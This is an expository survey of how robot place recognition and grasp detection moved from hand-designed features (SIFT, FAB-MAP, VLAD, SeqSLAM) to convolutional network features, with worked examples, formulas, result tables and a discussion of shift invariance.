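To build a vocabulary, a program collects descriptors from many training images and groups similar ones into clusters, called visual words. One cluster might contain descriptors of the top left corners of windows, and another descriptors of the crosspieces. The program then replaces each descriptor in a new image with the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs to produce the image's bag of visual words.

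Common words say little about a place, so the usual weighting reduces their influence:

$$w_i = \frac{n_i}{n}\,\log\frac{N}{N_i},$$

where word $i$ accounts for $n_i$ of the $n$ words in the image and occurs in $N_i$ of the $N$ stored images. If 900 of 1,000 stored images contain a window corner, the logarithm is about 0.1. For a piece of a clock face that occurs in only five images it is 5.3, so one clock word counts about as much as 50 window words. The program also keeps an inverted index, which lists for each word the images that contain it, and so it can skip images that share no words with the current view.

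A bag of visual words ignores where in the image each word occurred. That makes comparison fast and fairly tolerant of changes in viewpoint, but two images with the same parts in different arrangements get the same description, so the best matches still need geometric verification.

### FAB-MAP and the places that look alike

Most early bag-of-words systems assumed that the robot was somewhere on its map. A robot that is still exploring also has to recognise that a place is new. Cummins and Newman (2008), in *FAB-MAP*, treated this as a question of probability. Their system used SURF, a faster hand-designed relative of SIFT, and recorded only whether each of about 11,000 words was present. For a new view $Z_k$ and a stored place $L_i$, it computed

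$$p(L_i \mid Z^k) = \frac{p(Z_k \mid L_i)\; p(L_i \mid Z^{k-1})}{p(Z_k \mid Z^{k-1})},$$

where $Z^k$ stands for all the views up to now. The first factor on top measures how well the view fits the place, and the second how likely the robot was to be there, given its earlier views.

The denominator accounts for places that look alike. It is the probability of seeing the view anywhere, whether or not the place is on the map. Cummins and Newman represented places not on the map with 2,800 sample images of streets. A view of plain stone wall may fit a stored place very well, but if it also fits many of the samples, the denominator is large and the probability of a match stays low. FAB-MAP could reject pairs of images that shared nearly half their words and accept others that shared only 8%.

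It also accounted for words that tend to occur together. One window can produce five words from its different parts, so those words are not independent evidence. Cummins and Newman linked each word to one other word using a Chow Liu tree, the arrangement that best preserved the dependencies in their training images. With these links, the probability of seeing five particular window words together was 4,778 times higher than if the words had been treated as independent.

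Cummins and Newman tested FAB-MAP on two routes in Oxford, each about two kilometres long. At 100% precision, it reached 48% recall on a route chosen for its repetition, which included a cloister with identical arches, and 37% on city streets with traffic and moving shadows. A robot usually takes several images when it passes a place again, so 37% recall was enough to detect almost all the loop closures. They later used an inverted index to extend the method to a 1,000-kilometre trajectory, with an average update time of 14 milliseconds (Cummins and Newman, 2010).

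FAB-MAP's descriptors followed fixed rules, but its vocabulary and word statistics came from training images, so domain shift could affect it too. In one case it gave a high probability that two different places with iron railings were the same. The training images contained no railings, so the system had not learned that the visual words for railings occur together. But a preliminary indoor test with the vocabulary from outdoor streets still gave 46% recall at 100% precision, despite poorer images, a result Cummins and Newman found "quite surprising".

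### VLAD and DenseVLAD

A word count records how many descriptors fell into a cluster but not where in the cluster they fell. VLAD (vector of locally aggregated descriptors), which Hervé Jégou and colleagues introduced in 2010, keeps some of this information. For each cluster centre $c_k$, it adds up the differences between the centre and the descriptors $x$ nearest to it:

$$v_k = \sum_{x\,:\,\mathrm{NN}(x) = c_k} (x - c_k).$$

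Here $\mathrm{NN}(x)$ is the centre closest to $x$. The program joins the sums for all clusters into one long vector and scales it to length 1.

In a simplified example, each descriptor has two numbers and one cluster centre is at (2, 2). One image has descriptors (3, 1) and (2, 3) in this cluster. Their differences from the centre are (1, −1) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 0). Another image has descriptors (1, 2) and (2, 2), whose differences add up to (−1, 0). A bag of words would record a count of two for both images, but their VLAD sums point in opposite directions.

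Because each cluster now contributes a whole vector, a hundred or so clusters can replace thousands of visual words. With 128 clusters and SIFT's 128 numbers per feature, the combined vector has 16,384 entries, which programs usually compress. A robot can compare the resulting global descriptor with another image's in one step.

DenseVLAD, by Akihiko Torii and colleagues (2015), is a strong, late version of this approach. It computes SIFT descriptors on a dense grid of points instead of at detected keypoints. A keypoint's descriptor is useless if the detector doesn't find the same spot again, for instance after dark. The grid always has a point nearby, but it loses the size and direction that SIFT's detector would have assigned to each patch. *VPR-Bench*, a comparison of place-recognition methods by Zaffar, Garg and colleagues (2020), cites results in which DenseVLAD performed about as well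 as methods based on deep learning.

### Failure across the seasons

The Nordland railway recordings were a much harder test for the keypoint methods. They come from a Norwegian television documentary filmed from the driver's position on the 728-kilometre journey from Trondheim to Bodø. In winter, snow covers the whole landscape.

Neubert, Sünderhauf and Protzel (2015), in *Superpixel-based Appearance Change Prediction for Long-Term Navigation Across Seasons*, ran an open-source version of FAB-MAP on winter and spring images from this journey. Its highest recall was 0.025, with a precision of 0.08. At those rates, it would find 25 of 1,000 correct matches and report nearly 290 false ones. They had tried vocabularies from spring images, from winter images and from both, so a lack of snow in the training data cannot fully explain the result. They thought that FAB-MAP probably failed to detect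 features common to both seasons.

If so, geometric verification could not have corrected the failure. RANSAC would protect the map by rejecting most of the 290 false matches for lack of inliers, but it cannot create correct matches from keypoints that the detector never found. The robot would detect that it was lost but would not recover its position.

Local features worked in some seasonal tests. Neubert and colleagues describe earlier work by Valgren and Lilienthal, who used an upright version of SURF to recognise places across seasons with high success rates. But they tested only five places, needed high-resolution panoramic images and geometric checks, and may have benefited from buildings, which change less than vegetation.

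### SeqSLAM: sequences instead of keypoints

SeqSLAM compares whole images instead of keypoints. Sünderhauf, Neubert and Protzel (2013) describe its steps in *Are We There Yet?* and test their own version on the Nordland dataset. SeqSLAM shrinks each image to 64 by 32 pixels, divides it into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and stretches the brightness values in each square to the full range. Within each square, this largely cancels the same $aI + b$ lighting changes that SIFT's descriptor cancels. SeqSLAM then adds up the absolute pixel differences between each current image and every stored one, and adjusts these scores so that good matches stand out from their neighbours on the route.

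A single score is still unreliable, so SeqSLAM adds up the scores along a sequence. With $D_{i,q}$ as the adjusted difference between stored image $i$ and current image $q$, it looks for the starting point $i$ and relative speed $v$ that minimise

$$S(i,v) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} D_{\,i+vt,\;q+t}.$$

Suppose that the right image differs from the current one by only one standard deviation less than a typical wrong image does. Many wrong images will then match better by chance. Adding up the differences over ten frames increases the advantage tenfold, but increases the random variation only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, if it is independent from frame to frame. The right sequence is then about 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical wrong one. In the Nordland tests, sequences of 20 or 30 seconds worked very well and those under ten seconds much worse. With long sequences, however,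 the robot cannot recognise a stretch of road that it leaves before the sequence is complete.

In *On the Performance of ConvNet Features for Place Recognition*, Sünderhauf, Shirazi and colleagues (2015) measured SeqSLAM by its F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. FAB-MAP's precision and recall on Nordland correspond to an F1 of about 0.04.

| Test | What changed | SeqSLAM's F1 |
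|---|---|---|
| Nordland, spring and winter | season | 0.80 |
| Nordland, summer and winter | season | 0.64 |
| Campus walk, day and night, same side of the path | lighting | 0.44 |
| Campus walk, two daytime walks on opposite sides | viewpoint | 0.44 |
| Campus walk, day and night, opposite sides | both | 0.21 |

On Nordland, SeqSLAM scored slightly higher than the best single-image features from a convolutional network when matching spring to winter (0.80 against 0.75). On the campus walk, moving the camera two or three metres sideways, with little change in lighting, reduced its score to 0.44.

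The 2013 tests had already exposed this weakness. Sünderhauf, Neubert and Protzel cropped the Nordland images and shifted the winter crops sideways by up to six pixels, an eighth of the width. Performance fell dramatically, because SeqSLAM compares pixels at fixed positions and has no keypoints like SIFT's for matching an object that has moved within the image. They concluded that the good results on Nordland depended mainly on the train having the same viewpoint on every trip. They did not blame the sequence search, and suggested combining it with a better way of comparing single images. Milford, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Searching With Deep-Learnt Depth*, instead used a neural network's depth estimates to add artificial views of the route from other positions. Recall at 100% precision rose by a factor of 2.2, and the system could recognise a place from a different lane of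 the road.

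## How convolutional features replaced hand-designed ones

When Sünderhauf, Neubert and Protzel suggested combining SeqSLAM's sequence search with a better way of comparing single images, convolutional networks were already a candidate. These networks had been beating hand-designed features at identifying objects in photographs since 2012, and researchers could download trained ones for free. It was not obvious that a network trained to identify objects would also recognise a street corner in the snow, but testing this took little effort.

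### What a convolutional network computes

SIFT measures the horizontal gradient at a pixel by subtracting the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one. This is a small convolution. Three weights (−1, 0 and 1) slide along the image, and at each position the program multiplies them by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. For a row of pixels with values 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the result is 0, 40, 40, 0, and the large values mark the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the output moves with it to become 0, 0, 40, 40.

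A convolutional layer applies many such filters. The output of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is

$$y_k(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_k(c,u,v)\; x(c,\, si+u,\, sj+v)\Big),$$

where $x(c,\cdot,\cdot)$ is channel $c$ of the input (red, green or blue in the first layer), $w_k$ holds the filter's weights and $b_k$ is a constant. Replacing negative results with zero keeps the layers from collapsing into one, since a chain of purely linear steps is itself a single linear step. The stride $s$ is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions, so a stride of 4 gives about a quarter as many outputs in each direction. The outputs of one filter form a feature map, and the maps of one layer are the input channels of the next.

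Between some layers, the network also applies max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. In the example above, the largest of the four outputs is 40 both before and after the edge moves. Pooling therefore makes the result less sensitive to small shifts and discards some information about position, much as SIFT's histograms do.

AlexNet has five convolutional layers. *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fischer, Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2014) lists their sizes: 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in the first, 256 of 5 by 5 in the second, then 384, 384 and 256 of 3 by 3. Stride and pooling shrink the maps from 227 by 227 pixels at the input to 13 by 13 cells in the third layer, conv3. Each conv3 cell depends on a patch of the image 99 pixels wide, compared with 11 for a first-layer filter. The early filters can respond to little more than edges and patches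 of colour, while the later ones can respond to arrangements of edges, such as a window frame. Two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, follow the convolutions and have 4,096 values each. Every value in fc6 is a weighted sum over all positions in the image. A final layer gives a probability for each of 1,000 object names.

People choose the number of layers, the filter sizes and the strides, but training sets the weights. For each training photograph, the program computes the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the correct label. Backpropagation then computes how the loss changes with each weight, and the program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs for training.

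### Borrowing the activations

The 1,000 probabilities at the end are of little use for recognising a particular corridor. The earlier layers are more useful, because their values must carry enough information about the image for the last layer to separate 1,000 kinds of object. A program can feed an image into the network, stop at a chosen layer and read out all its values (the activations) as one long vector. It can then compare these vectors by distance, like any other descriptor, or train a simple classifier on them, without changing the network's weights.

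In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) tested how well features from one convolutional network worked on new tasks. They took 4,096 activations from OverFeat, a public network similar to AlexNet, and trained only a linear classifier for each task. The table compares their results with those of the best rival that used no convolutional network.

| Task (score in %) | Best rival | Activations alone | With augmentation |
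|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kinds of object, Pascal VOC 2007 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| 200 bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The plain activations lost three of the four comparisons. They won all four after Razavian and colleagues made two simple changes, adding cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaling the vector's entries. The best competing method on birds also used labels for the birds' body parts, and the best one on flowers first cut the flower out of its background, while the network's features relied on neither.

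These tasks all involve naming things, which is close to what the network had learned to do. Matching patches is different, and Fischer and colleagues expected the network to do badly at it because an object classifier might well ignore the fine structure that distinguishes one patch from another. They used the same detected regions for every method, so that only the descriptors differed, and matched 400 pairs of images made by rotating, zooming, distorting, relighting or blurring 16 photographs. AlexNet's fourth-layer features beat SIFT on every change except blur, typically by as much as SIFT beat raw pixels.

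Another network did even better. Fischer and colleagues had trained it on unlabelled images to recognise 16,000 random patches, each in 150 altered versions, some of them blurred. It also beat SIFT on blur, though not by much, but the alterations in training closely resembled those in the test, which favoured the network. SIFT was faster, taking about 3 milliseconds per patch on an ordinary processor, against 11 for AlexNet and 38 for the other network. In Dong and Soatto's tests of the same period, DSP-SIFT, a hand-designed method that needs no training, matched patches better than a convolutional network did.

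### The first tests on places

Chen and colleagues also used OverFeat in their 2014 place-recognition system. They converted each image to greyscale, evened out its brightness, shrank it to 256 by 256 pixels and recorded the output of each of the network's 21 layers, counting steps such as pooling as layers. For each layer, they computed the Euclidean distance between the outputs for every image from the first drive and every image from the second, and took the nearest image as the provisional match.

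Two filters then removed implausible matches. The first required the best matches for consecutive frames to lie within three positions of each other on the route. The second fitted a straight line to the latest matches and accepted them only if the line's slope, the ratio of the car's speeds on the two drives, was close to the expected value.

The well-known result, 85.7% recall at 100% precision against about 51% for SeqSLAM, measures the features and the match filters together. The convolutional system needed sequences of only 5 frames, where SeqSLAM had used 50, which suggests that its single-image comparisons were much better. But the two systems filtered their matches differently, so part of the gain may come from the filters.

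Chen and colleagues also found that the middle layers gave the best results on the main route. The later layers worked better when the viewpoint changed, both on a campus walk where the camera had moved up to five metres sideways and on a stretch of road that the car had driven in the opposite direction.

### AlexNet, layer by layer

In 2015 Sünderhauf and colleagues dropped the sequence filters to measure the features alone. They used AlexNet as trained on ImageNet. For each image, they found the stored image whose features were at the smallest cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). They accepted a match if it passed a ratio test like Lowe's, and varied the test's threshold to trace a precision-recall curve.

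The experiments used four datasets. In Nordland, the season changes but the viewpoint stays fixed. Gardens Point consists of three walks across a Brisbane campus, one on each side of the path by day and one on the right by night. St Lucia consists of footage from a car driven through a Brisbane suburb at five times of day over two weeks. The last covers offices, corridors, a food court and outdoor areas of the campus, recorded by a robot during the day and by a person with a different camera at dawn.

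The table gives F1 scores. SeqSLAM matched sequences of ten frames, while the network's features had only one image to go on.

| Test | pool1 | conv3 | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 | SeqSLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordland, spring to winter | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Nordland, summer to winter | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Nordland, spring to summer | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
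| Gardens Point, day left to day right | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Gardens Point, day right to night right | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Gardens Point, day left to night right | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Campus, robot to person | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Conv3 scored nearly as high as SeqSLAM even in the snow, and at least twice as high where the viewpoint changed. On St Lucia, conv3 averaged 0.98 and scored 0.96 on its worst drive, while fc7 averaged 0.72 and scored 0.38 on its worst.

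No single layer was best at everything. When the season changed from spring to winter, fc6 was almost useless, scoring 0.09 against conv3's 0.75. When only the side of the path changed, fc6 beat conv3 by 0.96 to 0.89. Sünderhauf and colleagues attribute the winter failure to the late layers, which capture what kind of place an image shows but too little to identify the specific place. On St Lucia, for example, fc6 and fc7 would represent every image as much the same suburban road. The first layer fails because simple edges and colours change too much with the weather.

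fc6 has the advantage on the opposite side of the path because its vector keeps less information about position than conv3's. The conv3 vector lists 384 values for each of 13 by 13 cells, 64,896 in all, and the cosine distance compares two vectors entry by entry. One cell corresponds to 16 pixels of a 227-pixel image. If the camera moves so that a doorway appears 60 pixels further left, its activations shift by almost four cells and are compared with those of a wall. In fc6, every value combines all positions, and the maps have gone through three rounds of pooling. Sünderhauf and colleagues tested this by shifting cropped Nordland images sideways. Every layer still worked well when the two crops overlapped by at least about 90%, and fc6 performed best when they overlapped less.

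They remark that whole-image descriptors like theirs are prone to errors when the viewpoint changes, and that keypoint-based methods such as FAB-MAP suffer less. This is reasonable, since a keypoint's descriptor moves with the keypoint. But they give no FAB-MAP score for the campus walks, so their results do not show how large the difference is. FAB-MAP had already failed on Nordland and St Lucia, where appearance was the main problem. At Gardens Point, the new features did worst when viewpoint and appearance changed together, from the left of the path by day to the right by night, and even conv3 dropped to 0.68.

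Speed was a further obstacle. Computing the features took 15 milliseconds on a graphics card, but comparing one image with 10,000 stored ones took about 3.5 seconds. Sünderhauf and colleagues replaced each vector with a string of 8,192 bits. Each bit records on which side of a random plane through the origin the vector lies. Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ fall on different sides with probability

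$$P(\text{bits differ}) = \frac{\theta}{\pi},$$

so the share of differing bits estimates the angle, and counting bits is very fast. The search time fell to 13 milliseconds and the memory by 99.6%, while the system kept about 95% of its recognition performance. That made it fast enough to search 100,000 places about three times a second.

Their last experiment compared AlexNet with Places205, a network of the same design trained to name kinds of scene instead of objects. Neither network was trained to tell one particular place from another. With the bit strings, Places205 scored 0.71 when the season changed from spring to winter, against AlexNet's 0.68, but it did slightly worse than AlexNet when the side of the path changed.

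### NetVLAD: training for the task itself

Arandjelović, Gronat and colleagues (2015), in *NetVLAD*, trained a network to do that. They kept the overall plan of the best hand-designed systems, which compute local descriptors and then pool them with VLAD. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, or of the deeper VGG-16, supplied the local descriptors, one for each cell. The difficulty was that VLAD assigns each descriptor $x_i$ to the nearest cluster centre $c_k$, so the assignment jumps from 0 to 1 as a descriptor crosses the border between clusters. Backpropagation depends on how a small change in a weight affects the result, and a jump provides no such information.

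NetVLAD replaces the jump with a gradual share,

$$\bar a_k(x_i) = \frac{e^{-\alpha \lVert x_i - c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_{k'} e^{-\alpha \lVert x_i - c_{k'}\rVert^2}}.$$

Suppose two centres are at squared distances of 1 and 2 from a descriptor. With $\alpha = 1$, the nearer centre gets a share of 0.73 and the other gets 0.27. With $\alpha = 10$, the nearer centre gets more than 0.9999, which is practically the same as ordinary VLAD.

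Expanding the squares makes the term $\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ cancel. The share then depends only on the values $w_k^T x_i + b_k$, with $w_k = 2\alpha c_k$ and $b_k = -\alpha\lVert c_k\rVert^2$, and the descriptor of the whole image becomes

$$V(j,k) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{w_k^T x_i + b_k}}{\sum_{k'} e^{w_{k'}^T x_i + b_{k'}}}\,\big(x_i(j) - c_k(j)\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the entries of a local descriptor. Arandjelović and colleagues then let training adjust $w_k$, $b_k$ and $c_k$ separately. This gives more freedom than VLAD has. If two different buildings keep producing similar differences from a cluster's centre, training can move $c_k$ to a point from which the differences no longer look alike.

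The training images came from Google Street View's Time Machine, which shows the same spots in different years and seasons. Each picture has a rough satellite position, but nothing indicates which pictures show the same thing. A picture $p_i$ from nearby may show the same façade as the query $q$ or the opposite side of the street, while a picture $n_j$ from far away counts as a different place. The loss allows for this by using only the best of the nearby pictures:

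$$L = \sum_j \max\Big(0,\; \min_i d^2(q,p_i) + m - d^2(q,n_j)\Big).$$

It is zero once every distant picture is further from the query than the best nearby one, by a margin $m$ in squared distance.

On street images from Pittsburgh, AlexNet trained in this way reached a recall@1 of 81.0%, compared with 55.0% for the same network with its ImageNet weights and ordinary VLAD. Arandjelović and colleagues report that RootSIFT with VLAD, which needs no network, beat most of the off-the-shelf networks on these tests. Their trained VGG-16 then beat RootSIFT, including on a Tokyo test where some of the query photographs were taken at night and all the stored ones in daytime.

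Training on pictures from different years greatly improved recall. With a simpler pooling step that keeps only each feature map's largest value, AlexNet had a recall@1 of 33.5% on a smaller Pittsburgh set before training. Training on pictures taken at the same time raised it to only 38.7%, because the network learned to rely on parked cars, which identify a street when all the pictures are from the same afternoon. Training on pictures from different times raised it to 68.5%.

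### Grasping before and after

Learned features replaced hand-designed ones in manipulation at about the same time. To pick up a mug, a robot with a two-finger gripper must choose where to put its fingers. A program can represent this choice as a tilted rectangle in the camera image, with two sides marking the gripper plates. It scores many candidate rectangles and tries the best one. In earlier systems, people designed the measurements used in the score, although training might set the weight of each one.

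*Deep Learning for Detecting Robotic Grasps* (Lenz, Lee and Saxena, 2013) also learned its features, but its network was not convolutional. The network had two fully connected layers of 200 units and took a patch of 24 by 24 pixels with seven values per pixel (three for colour, one for depth and three for the direction of the surface). The layers first learned to reconstruct their input from a few active units, which requires no labels. The whole network was then trained on rectangles that people had marked as good or bad grasps. Even before the training with labels, some of its features resembled handles and rims. To save time, a smaller network picked the 100 most promising rectangles and the larger one chose among them.

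| Test on the Cornell grasping dataset | Hand-designed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Is this rectangle a good grasp? (chance is 50%) | 84.7%, or 89.6% with added 3D shape features | 93.7% |
| Find a good grasp on an object absent from training | 58.3% | 75.6% |

A predicted grasp rectangle counts as correct if its angle is within 30 degrees of a marked rectangle's and their overlap is at least a quarter of the total area they cover. The 17-point gain is large, but it depended on a hand-designed correction for masked-out pixels, which appeared in some patches and biased the network's scores. Without that correction, the learned features found a good grasp on only 35.4% of new objects, far fewer than the hand-designed features did.

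The system picked up household and office objects in 84% of 100 trials with a Baxter robot and 89% of 100 with a PR2. Lenz and colleagues left out five objects that the grippers could not hold even with a grasp chosen by a person. A simple rule that aimed at the middle of the object succeeded in 31% of cases on a smaller set of 16 objects, but this is a weak baseline, so the comparison on the dataset is more informative. Both robots picked up a red cereal box every time, but Baxter failed to pick up a white one in two of four trials. Lenz and colleagues attributed this to the training images, which all had a white background, so the system had learned to treat white at the edge of a patch as a sign of a good grasp.

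Convolutional networks soon followed. *Classification based Grasp Detection using Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) describes how Redmon and Angelova used a modified AlexNet to predict the grasp directly, which significantly improved both accuracy and speed. Lenz and colleagues' two-stage search had been slow, taking 13.5 seconds per image.

### Why the field moved

Convolutional networks existed long before 2012. Arandjelović and colleagues date the basic principles to the 1980s and attribute the networks' later success to graphics processors (GPUs) and large sets of labelled images. A GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once, which suits convolution, an operation that applies the same filter at every position.

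Roboticists did not have to train the networks themselves. This helped because, as Chen and colleagues noted, very large place-recognition datasets were scarce. Razavian and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary researcher who lacks the time, GPU skills and labelled data to train a network. Their solution was to download OverFeat, which was already trained. Caffe, a free software package, also provided a trained AlexNet.

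In *Place Categorization and Semantic Mapping on a Mobile Robot*, Sünderhauf, Dayoub and colleagues (2015) put Places205, a network trained on 2.5 million web pictures, on a robot that labelled the rooms it drove through. The network needed no training images from the robot's own buildings and took about 30 milliseconds per picture. It had no category for ordinary doors, so they trained a small classifier on its activations, using 80 pictures of lift doors from an existing dataset and many pictures of other things. Training took 57 seconds. In a separate office test, the robot found eight of ten doors, with two false alarms. They released the system as a module for ROS, a software framework shared by many robots.

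Shared benchmarks made the gains hard to dispute. On SUN-397, a test with 397 kinds of scene, the best earlier method was the Fisher vector, a relative of VLAD, with 47.2% accuracy. A classifier on AlexNet's activations reached 46.2%, and the Places205 network then reached 54.3%.

Roboticists knew that keypoint methods, despite years of hand design, failed to match scenes between summer and winter. A borrowed convolutional network matched many of the same scenes from single images. This probably mattered more in robotics than in computer vision generally, because a robot that works outdoors has to work in every season.

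*Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) gives a rough measure of the trend at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Three language models scored the titles and abstracts of about 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024. One of the five scores, each from 0 to 10, rated how far the work relied on learning from data rather than human engineering. Its average rose throughout, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. No human experts checked the scores, and an abstract may mention learning because it is fashionable, but the timing fits the history well.

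The study also compared each paper's total across the five scores with its number of citations. Before 2015, the total never explained more than 5% of the variation in citations. For papers from 2015, it explained 17%, and each extra point (out of 50) was associated with about 15% more citations. This shows that researchers had begun to reward learning, but it doesn't show that learning made the papers better.

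### Sutton and Brooks on what happened to hand design

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) presents this change as one case of a general rule. He argues that methods that exploit growing computing power have always ended up beating those that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. He writes that vision researchers once searched for edges or SIFT features, but that "today all this is discarded" and modern networks keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

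The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within about a week that people still do the design work, but on different parts of the system. They designed convolution so that a network need not learn what an object looks like separately for every position in the image. They also choose the architecture, collect the training images and decide on the labels, all of which Brooks counts as building in knowledge. He adds that networks perform worse where nobody has built in features of human vision such as colour constancy, the ability to see a stop sign as red in any light. He also objects to the amount of power required. By his figure, a self-driving car's computers need about 2,500 watts, which a small robot cannot supply.

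NetVLAD's results allow a rough division of the credit. All four figures below are AlexNet's recall@1 on the smaller Pittsburgh set.

| Pooling step | ImageNet weights | Trained on places |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value of each map | 33.5% | 68.5% |
| VLAD or NetVLAD | 54.5% | 84.2% |

Training added 30 to 35 points, and the pooling step taken from hand-designed systems added 16 to 21. Learning contributed more, as Sutton would expect, but design mattered too. The choice of training pictures also supports Brooks. Arandjelović and colleagues knew that cars leave and buildings stay, and they built this knowledge into the network by selecting pictures from different years, which added about 30 points. They did not have to write a rule about cars, which supports Sutton.

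Sutton's argument is about the long run, and the experiment cannot settle it, because the advantage of a good pooling step might shrink with much more data. But "discarded" was too strong a description of robotics in 2019, because SuperGlue, which appeared that year, still accepted SIFT keypoints.

### Limits that roboticists saw

By then, some of the people who had brought these networks into robotics had listed what was missing. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) collects the views of eleven researchers after a 2016 workshop. It relies more on argument than on measurement.

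A network's output scores look like probabilities, but a score of 0.9 does not mean that the answer is right nine times in ten. A robot therefore cannot safely use the rules of probability to combine these scores with readings from its other sensors, which is how FAB-MAP combined a view with the robot's likely position.

The problem is worse for things the training data did not include. A linear classifier divides the space of descriptors in two, and each half extends without limit. An object unlike any in the training images can therefore lie far out on the "car" side and get a high score as a car. Benchmarks rarely reveal this because their test images usually all belong to known classes. Sünderhauf and colleagues think the features may be adequate for such objects and that the problem is mostly in the final decision step.

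Robots use explicit models of physics to plan and control their movements. These models apply almost everywhere but break down if their parameters are slightly wrong. Learned models are very robust within the range of their training data but unreliable outside it, and they need a lot of data. In one simulated task, a robot arm took about 50 million steps to learn to reach for a target from camera images. The training took 24 hours of computing and would have taken 53 days of continuous operation on the real arm.

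Their sharpest criticism is of how networks are tested. Researchers had attracted attention by fooling networks with carefully computed noise, but according to Sünderhauf and colleagues, rotating an object, changing its size or covering part of it is enough. They wanted researchers to test networks as psychologists test human vision, by starting from the view the network recognises best, changing one thing, such as the angle, in small steps, and recording where recognition fails.

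## Rotation, scale and small shifts

Sünderhauf and colleagues wanted tests that change one thing in small steps. Shifting an object in the image by even one pixel, the smallest step possible, can change a convolutional network's output. Rotating or resizing the object can degrade the network's performance much more.

### Why a small shift can change the output

A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so when the picture moves, the feature map moves with it. If $T$ shifts an image $I$ and $L$ is the layer, then, apart from effects at the image border,

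$$L(T(I)) = T(L(I)).$$

This is equivariance to translation, and it holds for any weights. Nothing similar holds for rotation. The filter (−1, 0, 1) responds to a change of brightness from left to right. If the picture turns by 90 degrees, a vertical edge becomes horizontal and the filter gives zero along it. Some other filter will probably respond to the horizontal edge, but the design doesn't guarantee any relation between its output and the first filter's. Changes of scale cause a similar problem, because a filter three pixels wide covers a smaller part of an object when the object looks larger.

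Even for translation, the equation requires a stride of 1. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the failure at a stride of 2 with the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling with a window and stride of 2 takes the larger value of each successive pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal shifts one place to the left, with the first value wrapping around to the end, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. This is not a shifted copy of the first output, and its sum is 4 instead of 2, so a final layer that averages over all positions would also give a different result.

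Max-pooling with a stride of two is equivalent to two steps. The first takes the larger of two neighbours at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and this output shifts by the same amount as the input. The second keeps every other value, so it keeps or drops the zeros depending on whether they are at odd or even positions. This is aliasing, which happens when samples are too far apart to record the detail in a signal. Aliasing also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards.

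A shift of two places would have done no harm in this example, but each further layer with a stride of two doubles the smallest shift that gives an exact match. In InceptionResNetV2, a large image classifier, the strides multiply to about 60. Azulay and Weiss (2018) therefore expect exact invariance for only one in $60^2$, or 3,600, possible shifts (*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*).

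### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test they cropped a square from the photograph and moved the crop by one pixel diagonally. In another they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. They also enlarged the small photograph from 100 to 101 pixels. People cannot see any of these changes, but in some of the tests the network's top label changed for nearly 30% of the photographs.

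The label changed much less often with cropped photographs. For three of the networks, it changed in 6 to 7% of cases with crops, compared with 18 to 20% with small photographs on black. This is because the networks were trained on randomly placed crops, so they had seen many shifts, but mostly of pictures that a photographer had composed. Nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre.

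To check this explanation, Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time, even with crops. This is a problem for robots, because their cameras record whatever is in front of them, including atypical views.

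### Blurring before subsampling

Signal-processing engineers have long avoided aliasing by blurring a signal before they discard samples. SIFT does the same, blurring the image before it drops every second pixel. Zhang added this blurring step to networks. In the example above, the program now takes the larger of two neighbouring values at every position, blurs the result with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and then keeps every other value. The original signal gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted one gives 0.75 four times. The outputs still differ, but less than before, and both add up to 3.

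Zhang retrained several networks with this change. In the table, consistency is how often a network gives the same label to two differently shifted versions of one ImageNet photograph. The blur is the strongest of the three Zhang tried on ImageNet.

| Network | Accuracy, before and after | Consistency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6%, 56.6% | 78.2%, 82.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9%, 72.5% | 86.5%, 87.8% |
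| ResNet50 | 76.2%, 77.0% | 89.2%, 91.3% |

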